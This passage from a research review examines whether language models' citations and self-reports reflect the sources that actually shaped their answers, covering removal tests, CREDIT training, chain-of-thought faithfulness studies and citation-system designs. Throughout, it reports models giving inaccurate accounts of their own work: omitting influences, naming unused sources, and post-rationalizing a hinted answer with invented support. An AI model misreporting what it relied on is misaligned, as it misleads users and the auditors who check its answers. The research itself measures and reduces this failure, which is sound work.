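Brink and colleagues say the third result shows that the probe doesn't merely detect whether the model has stored the fact. That seems right, but the probe may instead detect whether the passage contains the answer. In training, the passage contained the answer in every contextual example and in none of the memory examples, so the probe could have learned to separate them by this difference alone. The drop with unrelated passages suggests that this explains some of its performance. A probe that did this would label the Berlin answer as contextual even if the model had ignored both passages. Nobody can check the 87.1%, because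 there is no independent record of which source the model used in those cases.

The researchers also tested the probe on prompts that contradicted the model's memory, although its training included none. It scored between 0.77 and 0.81, while an earlier probe trained on conflicts scored between 0.64 and 0.76. The new probe's scores varied by subject. On Mistral-7B, it scored 0.84 on geography but only 0.37 on facts about companies, which were scarce in the probe's training data. An auditor needs each model's weights and a separate probe for each, although adding a model takes fairly little money and computing time. Brink and colleagues spent $2.33 on data generation and up to about 10 hours on one graphics processor.

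Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared a model's hidden states with and without a document to detect whether the document had been in its training data. They used Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as text the models had probably seen, and passages from after February 2018 as text they had not. Across nine models, their method's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, while methods based on the probability of the text scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

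On another benchmark, MIMIR, the method did no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in origin between MIMIR's two groups of documents. But both groups come from the same Wikipedia portion of a public training corpus, so a more worrying explanation is that the method partly detects the difference between older and newer articles. They state that the method can't show which source an individual answer used. A model may have seen a document in training and still take its answer from the copy in the prompt.

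When a model's memory and a passage agree on a fact, researchers could get better labels for which source the model used by making the two differ in wording. They could teach a model that an invented town's patron is "Saint Peter", in the way Trinh and colleagues taught their models cybersecurity, and then supply a passage that calls him "Simon Peter". The passage would contain no false value for the model to reject, and the name in the answer would suggest which source the model followed. The test would probably overstate use of the passage, since a model that remembers the fact may still adopt the passage's wording.

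## Asking the model what it relied on

An inline citation implies that the sentence came from the cited passage, so it is a self-report by the model. An auditor can also ask the model to end each answer with a list of the information it relied on. This takes one run and no access to the weights, so it would be the easiest test if the reports were accurate. To check them, researchers remove the information and see whether the answer changes.

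*Did the Model Use That?* runs this check on eleven commercial models, then trains smaller open models to report more accurately. Its main experiments use suggestions from a user instead of retrieved passages.

### Checking a report against removal

The researchers gave a model a question together with a user's tentative suggestion, such as that the answer is 32. They also asked the question four times without the suggestion and counted how many of those answers matched it. They then labelled the suggestion:

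- influential, if the model gave the suggested answer and at most one of the four reruns did;
- non-influential, if the model gave some other answer, or if at least three of the four reruns gave the suggested answer anyway;
- unscored, if the model gave the suggested answer and exactly two of the reruns did.

The first two rows of this table are real cases from an open model, and the last two are invented.

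| Question | Suggestion | Answer with it | Four answers without it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which character did Patrick Duffy play in *Dallas*? | J.R. Ewing | J.R. Ewing | Bobby Ewing, four times | Influential |
| How many houses are in a Monopoly set? | 32 | 32 | 32, four times | Non-influential |
| What is the capital of Germany? | Bonn | Berlin | Berlin, four times | Non-influential |
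| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra twice, Sydney twice | Unscored |

Between 1% and 6% of suggestions were unscored. The labels depend on a language model judging whether two answers match, and it sometimes gets this wrong. In one case the suggestion was "raindrops", and the reruns gave "rain" three times and "raindrops" once. The judge counted only one match, so the suggestion was labeled influential, although the model could clearly reach the answer without it.

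Every prompt included an instruction to end with a line naming any information the answer depended on, or "none" if the model had used only its own knowledge. The model can make a mistake on this line by leaving out a suggestion that influenced its answer (an omission) or by naming one that did not (a false attribution).

### Balanced accuracy and the commercial models

The researchers scored the reports by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct reports on influential cases with the share on non-influential ones. The overall share of correct reports would be misleading, because suggestions rarely change a strong model's answer. Claude Opus 5.5 had only 126 influential cases in about 3,400, so it could have been right about 96% of the time by always writing "none".

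GPT-5 mini named the suggestion in 71% of cases where it was influential and 65% of cases where it was not. It was therefore right on 71% of the first group and 35% of the second, for a balanced accuracy of (0.71 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.53. Always writing "none" would score (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.50, as would guessing.

All eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions, each asked once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. Here are six of the models.

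| Model | Named the suggestion when influential | Named it when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models named at most 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini named more, but they also named many that had made no difference. Models disclosed the influence elsewhere in the response in at most 3% of the influential cases the researchers checked.

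A model's accuracy can also vary with where the information appears. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8% of influential user suggestions, but it named 92% of influential answer keys in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) and made no false attributions there. That result comes from 40 influential cases, but it suggests that an auditor can't assume one rate for all sources.

The scores may partly reflect the wording of the instruction. A model that considered a suggestion and agreed with it could reasonably name it as something its answer depended on. The researchers tried a stricter instruction, to name only information without which the answer would be different. They tested it only on open models, and it didn't help much. One model with 14 billion parameters still named 44% to 46% of the suggestions that hadn't influenced its answers. Some omissions are also debatable.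 They cluster on questions about common misconceptions whose accepted answer has unusual wording, such as "No comment", which a model gives only if someone suggests it.

### Training the attribution line

The researchers' training method, CREDIT, uses the removal test to correct the model's own reports:

1. Ask the model a question with some external information, and save its reasoning, its answer and its attribution line.
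2. Ask the question four times without the information, and label the information as influential or non-influential.
3. Keep the reasoning and the answer, and replace only the attribution line. For influential information, the new line names the source and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise it reads "none".
4. Fine-tune the model on the corrected responses.

The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The table compares CREDIT with other approaches for user suggestions, using the open model Qwen3-8B and 105 test questions.

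| What the researchers did | Omissions | False attributions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Added the removal criterion to the instruction | 96% | 3% | 0.51 |
| Trained the model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Trained it on attribution lines taken from random other examples | 78% | 22% | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 14% | 14% | 0.86 |

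The fourth row shows that learning the format of the line did not help the model, so the improvement came from the labels. Three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90 on the same test. On the 1,708 questions used for the commercial models, the three main CREDIT models scored 0.79 to 0.81.

The result in the third row is the most surprising. For that baseline, the researchers took examples where the user's suggestion had influenced the answer and inserted a sentence into the reasoning saying so. After training, the model's reasoning distinguished influential from non-influential suggestions with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the accuracy of its final line stayed at chance. The training examples had kept the model's original final lines, many of which said "none", so the researchers retrained the model without training on that line. The scores barely changed, at 0.73 for the reasoning and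 0.50 for the final line.

The scores for user suggestions are less impressive than they look, because simply naming the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it does almost as well, scoring between 0.76 and 0.89. This rule works because a model that gives a wrong answer that the user suggested almost always got it from the suggestion. Users can see this agreement without a report from the model.

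Reports are more useful when the answer agrees with the suggestion and the user wants to know whether the model would have given that answer anyway. In those cases the rule scores 0.50 by construction, while the three main CREDIT models scored between 0.69 and 0.82. A correct citation always agrees with its claim, so this lower range is the better guide to how much such training might help with citations.

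A classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer predicted whether the suggestion had influenced the model's answer with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the model's attribution line raised the AUROC to 0.87. The trained models may largely have learned which questions they tend to get wrong, and the researchers don't claim that the models can observe their own processing.

### Unseen kinds of information, and the remaining errors

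CREDIT also improved reports on two kinds of information that the training left out. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 on answers hidden in a question's metadata, and from 0.68 to 0.79 on suggestions from users who claimed expertise. With different wording, the gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08. Accuracy on notes in the system prompt barely rose, from 0.62 to 0.63.

Training Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions made its reports about tool outputs worse, lowering its score from 0.72 to 0.53. On a separate set of questions, it wrote "none" for 63 of 75 influential tool outputs, apparently because it had learned to name either a user's suggestion or nothing.

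Across all kinds of information except retrieved passages, the CREDIT version of Qwen3-8B got 339 of its 2,121 reports wrong, or about one in six. Annotators examined 50 omissions and 50 false attributions. In 48 of the false attributions, the model already knew the answer but still wrote that it wouldn't have given it without the information. In 32 of the omissions, the model presented an answer it had taken from the information as its own knowledge.

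In one omission, the question was whom Ramón Mercader assassinated, and the metadata listed "Fidel Castro" as the verified answer. Without the metadata, the model answered "Leon Trotsky" all four times. With it, the model answered "Fidel Castro" and noted at the end of its reasoning that it had relied on the metadata, but its final attribution line read "none". Among responses whose reasoning drafted an attribution line, 26% contradicted the draft in the final line after training, compared with 2% before.

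### Reports on retrieved passages

The researchers tested retrieved passages separately, using 200 science questions from a benchmark called FaithEval. Each question comes with a passage that supports a wrong answer.

Untrained models made the opposite mistake here by often naming passages that hadn't influenced them. Qwen3-8B named the passage 98% of the time when it was influential and 65% of the time when it wasn't, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66. After CREDIT training with three random seeds, it named 86% to 92% of influential passages and 21% to 38% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.77 to 0.84. Training on user suggestions alone lowered balanced accuracy to 0.56.

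These results are closer to what an auditor of citations needs, but they rest on less evidence. The labels used one rerun without the passage instead of four, each prompt had a single passage, and the passages all argued for false answers. The researchers also tried a benchmark of retrieved documents containing misinformation, but it produced only five to eight influential cases, too few to score. They didn't test the commercial models on retrieved passages, so the range of 0.50 to 0.66 doesn't directly measure how accurately those models cite documents.

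### What written reasoning discloses

A larger body of research tests whether a model's written reasoning mentions the cues that changed its answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as the claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept only the cases where the model switched to the cued answer, then used a judge model to decide whether the reasoning described the cue as an influence on the answer.

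DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. R1's rate fell to 34% when the cue was a long argument for one option, and to 25% when it was a black square that marked the right answers in earlier examples. When the user replied "Are you sure?", all the models rarely described the influence.

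Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on twelve open reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers that the hint influenced. Young also reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where those models chose a wrong answer that a hint had pointed to.

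| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

This matches the CREDIT baseline that acknowledged influence only in its reasoning. But the 55.4% doesn't measure concealment, because many of these answers were a single letter with no explanation. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention a hint in any of its 819 answers, and in most of the grader-hint cases it gave only the letter. Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "evaluation", which could appear in long reasoning for other reasons. A model might also have chosen some of the wrong answers without the hint.

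A smaller number of cases are more troubling. On a question about urinary catheters in diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported option B, while the hint pointed to D. The model answered D and defended it with a medical explanation that appeared nowhere in its reasoning. This is the same behavior as post-rationalization in citations, except that the model invented its support instead of finding it in a passage.

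Models can also learn to predict whether something influenced their answers and still leave it out of their explanations. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted random words into questions and trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict, yes or no, whether a word had changed their answer. Training raised the correlation between the predictions and the actual effect from −0.01 to 0.54 for one model and from 0.11 to 0.55 for the other. When asked to explain their answers, the models still often failed to mention the inserted words.

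In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models on pairs of ordinary questions rather than artificial hints, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one model but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning turned on. These rates and those from the hint tests measure different failures, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat either as a general rate of unfaithful reasoning.

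### How a model produces a report on its source

A model that says its answer came from a document might be rereading the document and checking that the answer is there. Its report would then be no better than a check of whether the document supports the answer. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models in *Context or Knowledge*. They gave each model a one-sentence document and a question, let it answer, and then asked whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

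As a model reads, it stores numbers for each token in the key-value cache, where later tokens can look them up. By editing the cache, researchers can change what the model can look up without changing the answer it has already given. In one test, the document said that the capital of France is Tokyo, and the models answered "Tokyo". The researchers then replaced the document in the cache with a sentence about Canada. The models could quote the new sentence, but in every run they still reported that the answer came from the document.

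In another test, two runs both answered "Paris", one with a document that said so and one with an irrelevant sentence. When the researchers copied the stored numbers for the question and answer from one run to the other, the model's report of what it had relied on changed to match the run they had copied from, again every time. So the report depends on something the model stored while answering.

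This is evidence against simple rereading, but it doesn't show that the reports are accurate. The stored state could record that the model used the document or just that the document contained the answer, and Afendulev and colleagues say their experiments can't tell which. They did find a link to actual use. Pushing the stored numbers in the same direction while the model was answering made it switch between the document's answer and its own in 51% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the direction.

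The models knew every fact in the study, so the runs with a true document are versions of the Berlin example. In at least 92% of those runs, the model reported that its answer came from the document. Removing the document wouldn't have changed the answer, so *Did the Model Use That?* would count these reports as false attributions. But the prompt told the models to use a relevant document, so they may have copied the answer from it, and a removal test can't rule that out.

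### From suggestions and hints to citations

The rates from hint experiments aren't estimates of citation faithfulness. Most of these experiments count only the hints a model used but didn't mention, so a model that mentioned every hint would get a perfect score, whether or not it used them. Citations tend to fail in the opposite way, by naming sources the model didn't rely on. The larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested cited passages for most of the claims they made from memory, and the untrained Qwen3-8B similarly named passages that made no difference. A model may also have learned not to mention a user's hints, whereas a system with retrieved passages is supposed to cite them.

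The gap between reasoning and final answer probably also exists for citations, so a source that influenced the answer may appear only in the reasoning. An auditor who can see the reasoning should search it for passages that the answer doesn't cite.

To cite a source, a model must also choose among several passages. The closest test of this put two pieces of information with conflicting answers in one prompt, and counted a model's report as correct only if it named the piece that influenced its answer. The CREDIT models scored 0.75 to 0.79. When that piece was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models named it only 8% to 9% of the time.

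The researchers didn't test pieces that agree, which are more common in retrieval. The definition would label both passages about the village's founding year as non-influential, and a model trained on such labels would learn to write "none" for an answer that needed at least one of them.

An auditor can also ask the model to predict how its answer would change if an input were removed. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked models that take both images and text what they would answer if one of the inputs were missing, then removed it. In one check, the researchers reworded the request in four ways for two models. The answers changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons, and less often in 4. The wording also had a large effect on the predictions. On one dataset, the median predicted rate of change rose from 10.3% to 32.0% when the researchers left out a statement that repeating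 the answer was normal. If models underestimate the effect of retrieved passages in the same way, an auditor who relied on their predictions would miss some of the passages that affected the answer.

An auditor who can rerun the model has little reason to rely on its reports. In *Did the Model Use That?*, a single rerun without the suggestion matched labels based on four reruns with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though that figure is somewhat inflated because the rerun was one of the four. Reports are mainly useful to someone who sees only a finished answer, or when a source cannot be removed cleanly, such as a tool result partway through an agent's work. Even in these cases, the researchers warn that a user may take a report of "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge.

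## Building systems whose citations reflect use

Developers can also reduce unfaithful citations by changing how a system produces them. A design can make the cited passage a cause of the claim, or make the citation reflect more accurately what the claim depended on. Many designs do neither and only find a passage that better supports the claim. Published results rarely show which of these a design achieves, because nearly all of them measure whether the cited passage supports the claim.

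### Choosing the evidence before writing

A system that cites as it writes usually has every passage in its prompt, so any passage can affect any sentence. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, have the system pick its evidence before it writes anything:

1. Select short spans of the documents that bear on the question.
2. Group the spans into clusters, one for each sentence of the planned answer.
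3. Write each sentence from its cluster and the sentences already written, and cite the cluster.

If the writing step sees only the cluster, passages outside it cannot affect the sentence directly. This makes it much easier to test whether the model used a passage. In the village example, passage A had a leave-one-out score of 0.05 because passage B states the same year. If the system selects A and writes from A alone, the score rises to 2.85. An auditor who runs a substitution test also has fewer copies of the fact to change.

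Other passages can still affect the output indirectly. They can influence which spans the model selects, and a later sentence can repeat a fact from an earlier one without citing its source. Hiding the earlier sentences would prevent this repetition but make some sentences less cohesive. In a check of 113 sentences, about 30% were more cohesive when the model could see what it had already written.

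The published system doesn't fully isolate the spans either. In the version that prompts Gemini, the writing step receives the documents with the selected spans marked and an instruction to cover all and only the marked text. Some of the unselected text in the prompt apparently gets into the answers. Annotators judged that 109 sentences lacked full support from their spans. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the next one. One output names Obama where the cited text has only "the president". The name could have come from a neighboring sentence or from the model's memory.

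The fine-tuned version is stricter because its writing model receives a single cluster and the earlier sentences, according to the paper's appendix. On long-form questions, an entailment checker found support for 52.7% of the fine-tuned version's sentences, compared with 89.3% for the best prompted version. But the fine-tuned model, with 447 million parameters, is much smaller than Gemini, so the gap doesn't show how much isolation reduces support.

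The prompted version makes answers easier to check. On the same questions, its citations averaged 48 tokens per sentence, compared with 2,153 for a standard prompt, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Annotators needed 35 seconds to check an answer instead of 59, and judged 94.4% of sentences fully supported instead of 87.6%. On news summaries, though, the standard prompt had better support, at 89.3% against 79.9%.

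None of this stops the model from relying on memory. A model that has memorized Berlin as the capital can select a span that supports Berlin and skip one that supports Bonn. This is post-rationalization at an earlier stage, where it may do more harm because the writing step then receives only the evidence that agrees with the model's memory. The model can also rely on memory when it writes the sentence, in which case deleting the selected span would barely change the probability of "Berlin".

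*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit how each sentence of an answer comes from its sources. A language model first writes a small program for each sentence, listing the source sentences to use and whether to paraphrase, compress or fuse them, or extract one verbatim. Separate model calls then carry out these operations, and the source sentences listed in the program become the citations. For example, a sentence fused from source sentences 2 and 101 cites both.

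With GPT-4o, this raised the F1 score for document-level support from 62.7 to 87.1 on ASQA and from 55.4 to 94.4 on a set of long-form questions. Answer accuracy fell from 44.0 to 41.0 on ASQA and from 39.4 to 32.3 on the long-form questions. Human evaluation and stronger automatic metrics showed smaller losses.

Wan and colleagues describe these citations as contributive. That description is better supported here than for ordinary citations, because the cited sentences were the input to the step that wrote the claim. But the model that wrote the program had been given all the documents, and the program can include guidance on what the fused sentence should emphasize. If that guidance mentions Berlin, the name can enter the answer from the guidance instead of the cited sentence. An auditor can check for this by reading the program or by rerunning one operation with the cited sentence changed.

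The claim is much weaker when the method is applied to finished text. The model then receives an existing answer and writes a program that could have produced it. The resulting citations matched human annotations of the relevant sentences with an F1 of 47.4, compared with 7.8 for simply prompting a model for citations. But the model would write the same program for an answer written from memory, so the program gives no evidence of how the original model produced the answer.

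The order of the steps matters more than their number. *VeriCite* (Qian and Fan, 2025) also extracts evidence before writing the final answer, but it first drafts an answer using all the passages. An NLI model then checks the draft's claims, another step gathers evidence, and a last step combines the draft and the evidence. Content the draft took from memory or from uncited passages can remain in the final answer, so this procedure mainly improves the match between claims and citations.

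### Training the model with removal scores

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal tests as a training signal. They keep a statement *r* fixed and score a proposed citation *E*, a set of sentences from the context *C*, in two ways:

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C)

The reward is the sum, in which log p(r | C) cancels out:

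reward = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose the model gives a village's founding year a probability of 0.90 with the whole context, 0.01 without the cited sentence, and 0.95 with only that sentence. Necessity is log(0.90 / 0.01) = 4.50, sufficiency is log(0.95 / 0.90) = 0.05, and the reward is their sum, 4.55. If the model instead cites an irrelevant sentence, the year's probability is about 0.01 with only that sentence and 0.90 without it, so the reward is −4.50.

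The reward behaves differently when sources duplicate each other or when the model can state the fact without them. The table applies the formula to the earlier invented examples, in which passages A and B both state the answer. The calculation treats adding or deleting an irrelevant passage as having no effect.

| Citation | Reward, village (unknown to the model) | Reward, Berlin (known to the model) |
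|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| A only | 0 | 0 |
| An irrelevant passage | −2.9 | −0.1 |
| No citation | −2.9 | −0.1 |

For the village, the reward clearly separates good citations from bad ones, although citing A alone gets no reward because B can take its place. For Berlin, the citations rank in the same order, but their rewards span only 0.2. Side effects of deleting text, such as a shorter prompt, could easily be that large, so the choice between citations is nearly arbitrary. The reward also never favors leaving the claim uncited, because an empty citation scores no better than an irrelevant one. Even when a model answers from memory, the reward pushes it to cite whichever passage helps a little.

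Citing the entire context would also score 2.9 for the village, so the formula doesn't discourage citing too much. Chuang and colleagues therefore limit citations longer than one sentence to 384 tokens.

The system uses the reward in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes ten candidate citations for each statement, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. About five candidates remained on average after duplicates were removed. The system also uses the reward to train the model with SimPO, a method that makes the preferred response in a pair more likely. The two responses contain the same statements, but the preferred one has the best-scoring citations and the other has the original citations. When the original citations were shorter, random nearby sentences were added to them, because otherwise the model learned to cite more text. F1 on Hotpot QA was 71.5 with this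 step and 60.5 without it, compared with 64.1 before this training.

The starting model was LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to cite sentences. The test was LongBench-Cite, which has five sets of questions and tasks about long documents. The F1 scores come from GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences support each statement.

| Source of the citations | F1 | Average citation length (tokens) |
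|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to cite | 19.7 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ContextCite, 32 deletions | 64.3 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ContextCite, 256 deletions | 68.9 | 101 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 84 |
| LongCite-8B with best-of-N | 77.5 | 93 |
| LongCite-8B with training | 77.9 | 106 |
| LongCite-8B with both | 79.1 | 95 |
| Claude Citations (commercial) | 81.3 | 89 |

Notably, a reward based only on removal improved scores for support, but the F1 scores don't show whether the citations became more faithful. To test that, an auditor would need the share of citations whose removal changes the claim, measured before and after training, on facts the model knows and facts it doesn't. One of the five datasets is Hotpot QA, whose questions the search agents in *DeepStress* could often answer from memory.

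Best-of-N changes only the citations, so it can't make a claim depend more on its source. The training pairs also differ only in their citations, and answer correctness hardly changed, from 69.6 to 69.8. SelfCite therefore aims to make the citation a better record of dependence that already exists, and it succeeds only where that dependence is large enough to measure. In one example from the paper, the best citation for a statement had a reward of 0.578, compared with 0.547 for one that left out a relevant sentence and included an irrelevant one.

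With other training methods, what the model learns depends on what is rewarded. Khan and Bhuyan saw no clear improvement in agents rewarded for correct answers. *REFACT* (2026), which trains models to cite evidence in their reasoning, likewise reports only modest and inconsistent gains from rewarding correct answers and proper formatting. In *RSAT* (2026), which trains models to cite table cells, removing the "faithfulness" reward from one model's training cut its faithfulness score from 0.977 to 0.117. The model still cited real cells and answered about as accurately as before, so a developer who monitored only answers and formatting would have missed the drop.

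Training on labelled examples has a similar limit. *GenProve* (2026) builds a dataset in which GPT-4o, with human screening, links each sentence of a reference answer to source sentences and records whether it quotes, compresses or draws an inference from them. A model trained on these labels can learn to imitate how the text of an answer relates to its sources without learning to report which passage affected its own answer.

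### Replacing the model's citations with computed ones

A developer can also ignore the markers that the model writes and compute citations from attribution scores. MIRAGE does this with gradients, and Chuang and colleagues describe a way to do it with ContextCite:

1. Discard every source sentence with a score below 1.5.
2. Merge neighboring sentences that remain, and give the merged span the highest of their scores.
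3. Convert the scores into shares that add up to 1.
4. Cite the spans in order of their shares until they cover 70% of the total, up to four spans.

In the village example, ContextCite's linear model gave passages A and B a weight of about 2.6 each. Each weight exceeds 1.5 and is half of the total, so the system cites both passages. This is better than citing neither, as the near-zero leave-one-out scores would suggest. In the Berlin example, the same calculation gives each passage a weight of about 0.37, so the system cites neither.

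In the table above, this method works far better for Llama-3.1-8B than prompting the model to cite. It takes 32 to 256 extra runs per answer, although the same runs can be used for every statement. Best-of-N takes about ten runs per statement, two for each distinct candidate, and a model trained with SelfCite needs no extra runs. All of these methods need the probabilities that the writing model assigns to its own text, which many commercial services don't provide.

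Computed citations can also send readers to an influential passage that doesn't support the claim, such as the note saying an encyclopedia entry is out of date. A support check could filter these out, but it would also hide any passage the model misread. It makes more sense to record influence and support separately and show readers only the passages that have both.

Some systems choose citations after the answer is written, without measuring which sources influenced it. *MEGAMEM* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for very large document collections in which a separate module picks the sources once the answer is fixed. The module cut the average number of reported documents from 5.00 to 2.31 without changing answer quality. It receives only the answer and the loaded documents, so it can't identify an unused document that happens to support the answer, although Song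 and colleagues say that it removes "unsupported or unused" sources.

### Marking claims that come from memory

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a faithful model should cite itself or omit the citation when it answers from memory. This is the only design here that accurately labels the Berlin answer when the model used no passage, but the system has to detect when it has answered that way.

Schreieder and colleagues describe systems that determine while writing whether to search for evidence. If such a system wrote a sentence before retrieving anything, the sentence could not have come from a retrieved passage, and the log would show this.

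Once passages are in the prompt, the label depends on a detector or on the model's own report. The detectors that Abbas and colleagues tested were wrong in more than half of their flags, and training such as CREDIT improves a model's reports but leaves many mistakes. Scaling the internal components identified in *How Do LLMs Cite?* changes how often a model cites, which is different from whether its citations reflect use. Running the model without the passages can at least justify the weaker label that it would probably have given the same answer without them.

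A missing citation is a poor way to show that a sentence came from the model's memory. When Wan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to cite documents as it wrote, 40% of its sentences on long-form questions had no citation. A reader can't tell whether such a sentence came from memory or the model just failed to add a citation. A citation can also be missing because of how a system decides when to cite. *SAFE* (2025) predicts from a sentence's features how many references it needs, which can be zero, but this doesn't show where the model got the sentence.

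Omitting a citation also takes away evidence that a reader could have used. If passage 1 states that Berlin is the capital, a link to it helps a reader check the answer, whether or not the model used the passage. A label such as "from the model's own knowledge; passage 1 agrees" would keep the link and separately identify where the answer came from.

Current benchmarks discourage systems from leaving claims from memory uncited. Wan and colleagues count uncited sentences as a failing and report that their own system produces none, but that system has no way to mark a sentence as coming from memory. On LongBench-Cite, recall measures how fully the cited text supports each statement, so a system that left a claim from memory uncited could score worse than one that attached a matching passage.

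### What a commercial citation feature can guarantee

Software can guarantee that a quoted passage exists. For their prompted system, Slobodkin and colleagues search the documents for each span the model selects and drop any span that isn't there. Their fine-tuned models can't produce a span with invented wording, because a filter gives a score of minus infinity to any token that would create a sequence of words absent from the documents. Both methods only compare strings, so neither tests whether the passage supports the claim or whether the model used it. A developer's promise that citations point to real text in the user's documents has the same limitation.

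Developers can measure whether cited passages support a model's statements, but they can't guarantee it. In January 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Citations, a feature that returns citations along with responses. Chuang and colleagues tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got the F1 of 81.3 in the table above. On one dataset, DuReader, its precision was 99.7, so nearly every cited passage supported its statement. For Chinese text, the feature initially cited passages of about 800 tokens because it did not split the text into sentences properly. The researchers had to split the text themselves to get the 89-token average. Even if the long citations contained supporting text, they might have been little help to a reader.

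None of these figures measures whether the model used the sources it cited. When Chuang and colleagues tested the feature, Anthropic had not published how it worked, so they could not tell whether its design made the model more likely to use those sources. A customer who supplies the documents can run a substitution test to check whether the model uses them.

Verbatim quotation comes closest to guaranteeing that the model used the source it cites. If software copies a sentence from the document into the answer, instead of having the model write it out, the quoted words come from that document. The model's memory can still affect which sentence it chooses to quote, and the text it writes around the quotation needs a separate test of whether the model relied on the source.

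## Planning and reporting an audit of cited answers

A hypothetical service answers history questions for a public archive. For each question, it retrieves five passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer that cites one passage for each claim. The archive corrects its documents as historians revise dates, and it wants to know whether the answers will change too. An auditor samples 500 questions, half about national history and half about local history, and collects 1,500 cited claims from the answers.

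### What each level of access allows

| The auditor has | Tests this allows |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | All of them, including patching activations and reading attention |
| Probabilities for text the auditor supplies | Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and ContextCite, plus everything in the rows below |
| An interface that accepts the auditor's documents | Substitution, planting, and removal with newly written answers |
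| Only the finished product | Support checks, and questions about facts that changed recently |

Some interfaces return probabilities only for the words the model has just written, which isn't enough for leave-one-out scores.

Auditors who can supply documents but can't see probabilities face two further limits. First, according to *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning models, commercial interfaces typically don't let a user write the start of the model's response, so an auditor can't hold the model's reasoning fixed while changing a passage. Second, commercial models may refuse to repeat an edited passage. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet reported as written only 66.7% of document claims that conflicted with what it would otherwise say. A substitution test on such a model would count some of these refusals as answers from memory.

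### What outsiders have tested in closed products

Most audits of commercial search products test whether the cited source supports the claim. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across search engines and research agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another evaluation, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Neither range measures whether the model used the sources it cited.

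Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) come closest to testing whether a finished product uses its sources. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, they collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, about these facts with its own web search turned on. This works like a substitution test, except that the facts changed in reality instead of being edited by researchers. A model that gives the new value probably got it from the search, though Luna also got 24 of 103 open questions right without searching.

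An old value is harder to interpret, because the model may have remembered it or read it on an outdated page. Five months after Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive, Luna confirmed that Chriss held the job and cited an outdated article on PayPal's own site, which it may well have used. When the researchers built a fixed set of search results for each fact, the page previews (snippets) contained the old club for 33 of 47 sports facts.

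Luna searched in every run but opened no page in 53.6% of them, so the search results were the only web content it could have used in those runs. In 2.6% of its graded answers, it cited a page that contradicted the answer. This never happened with control facts, which had not changed. Walters and colleagues call these citations unfaithful, but they are also incorrect, so a support check could find them. Unfaithful and incorrect citations overlap on these questions because an outdated value from memory contradicts any up-to-date page.

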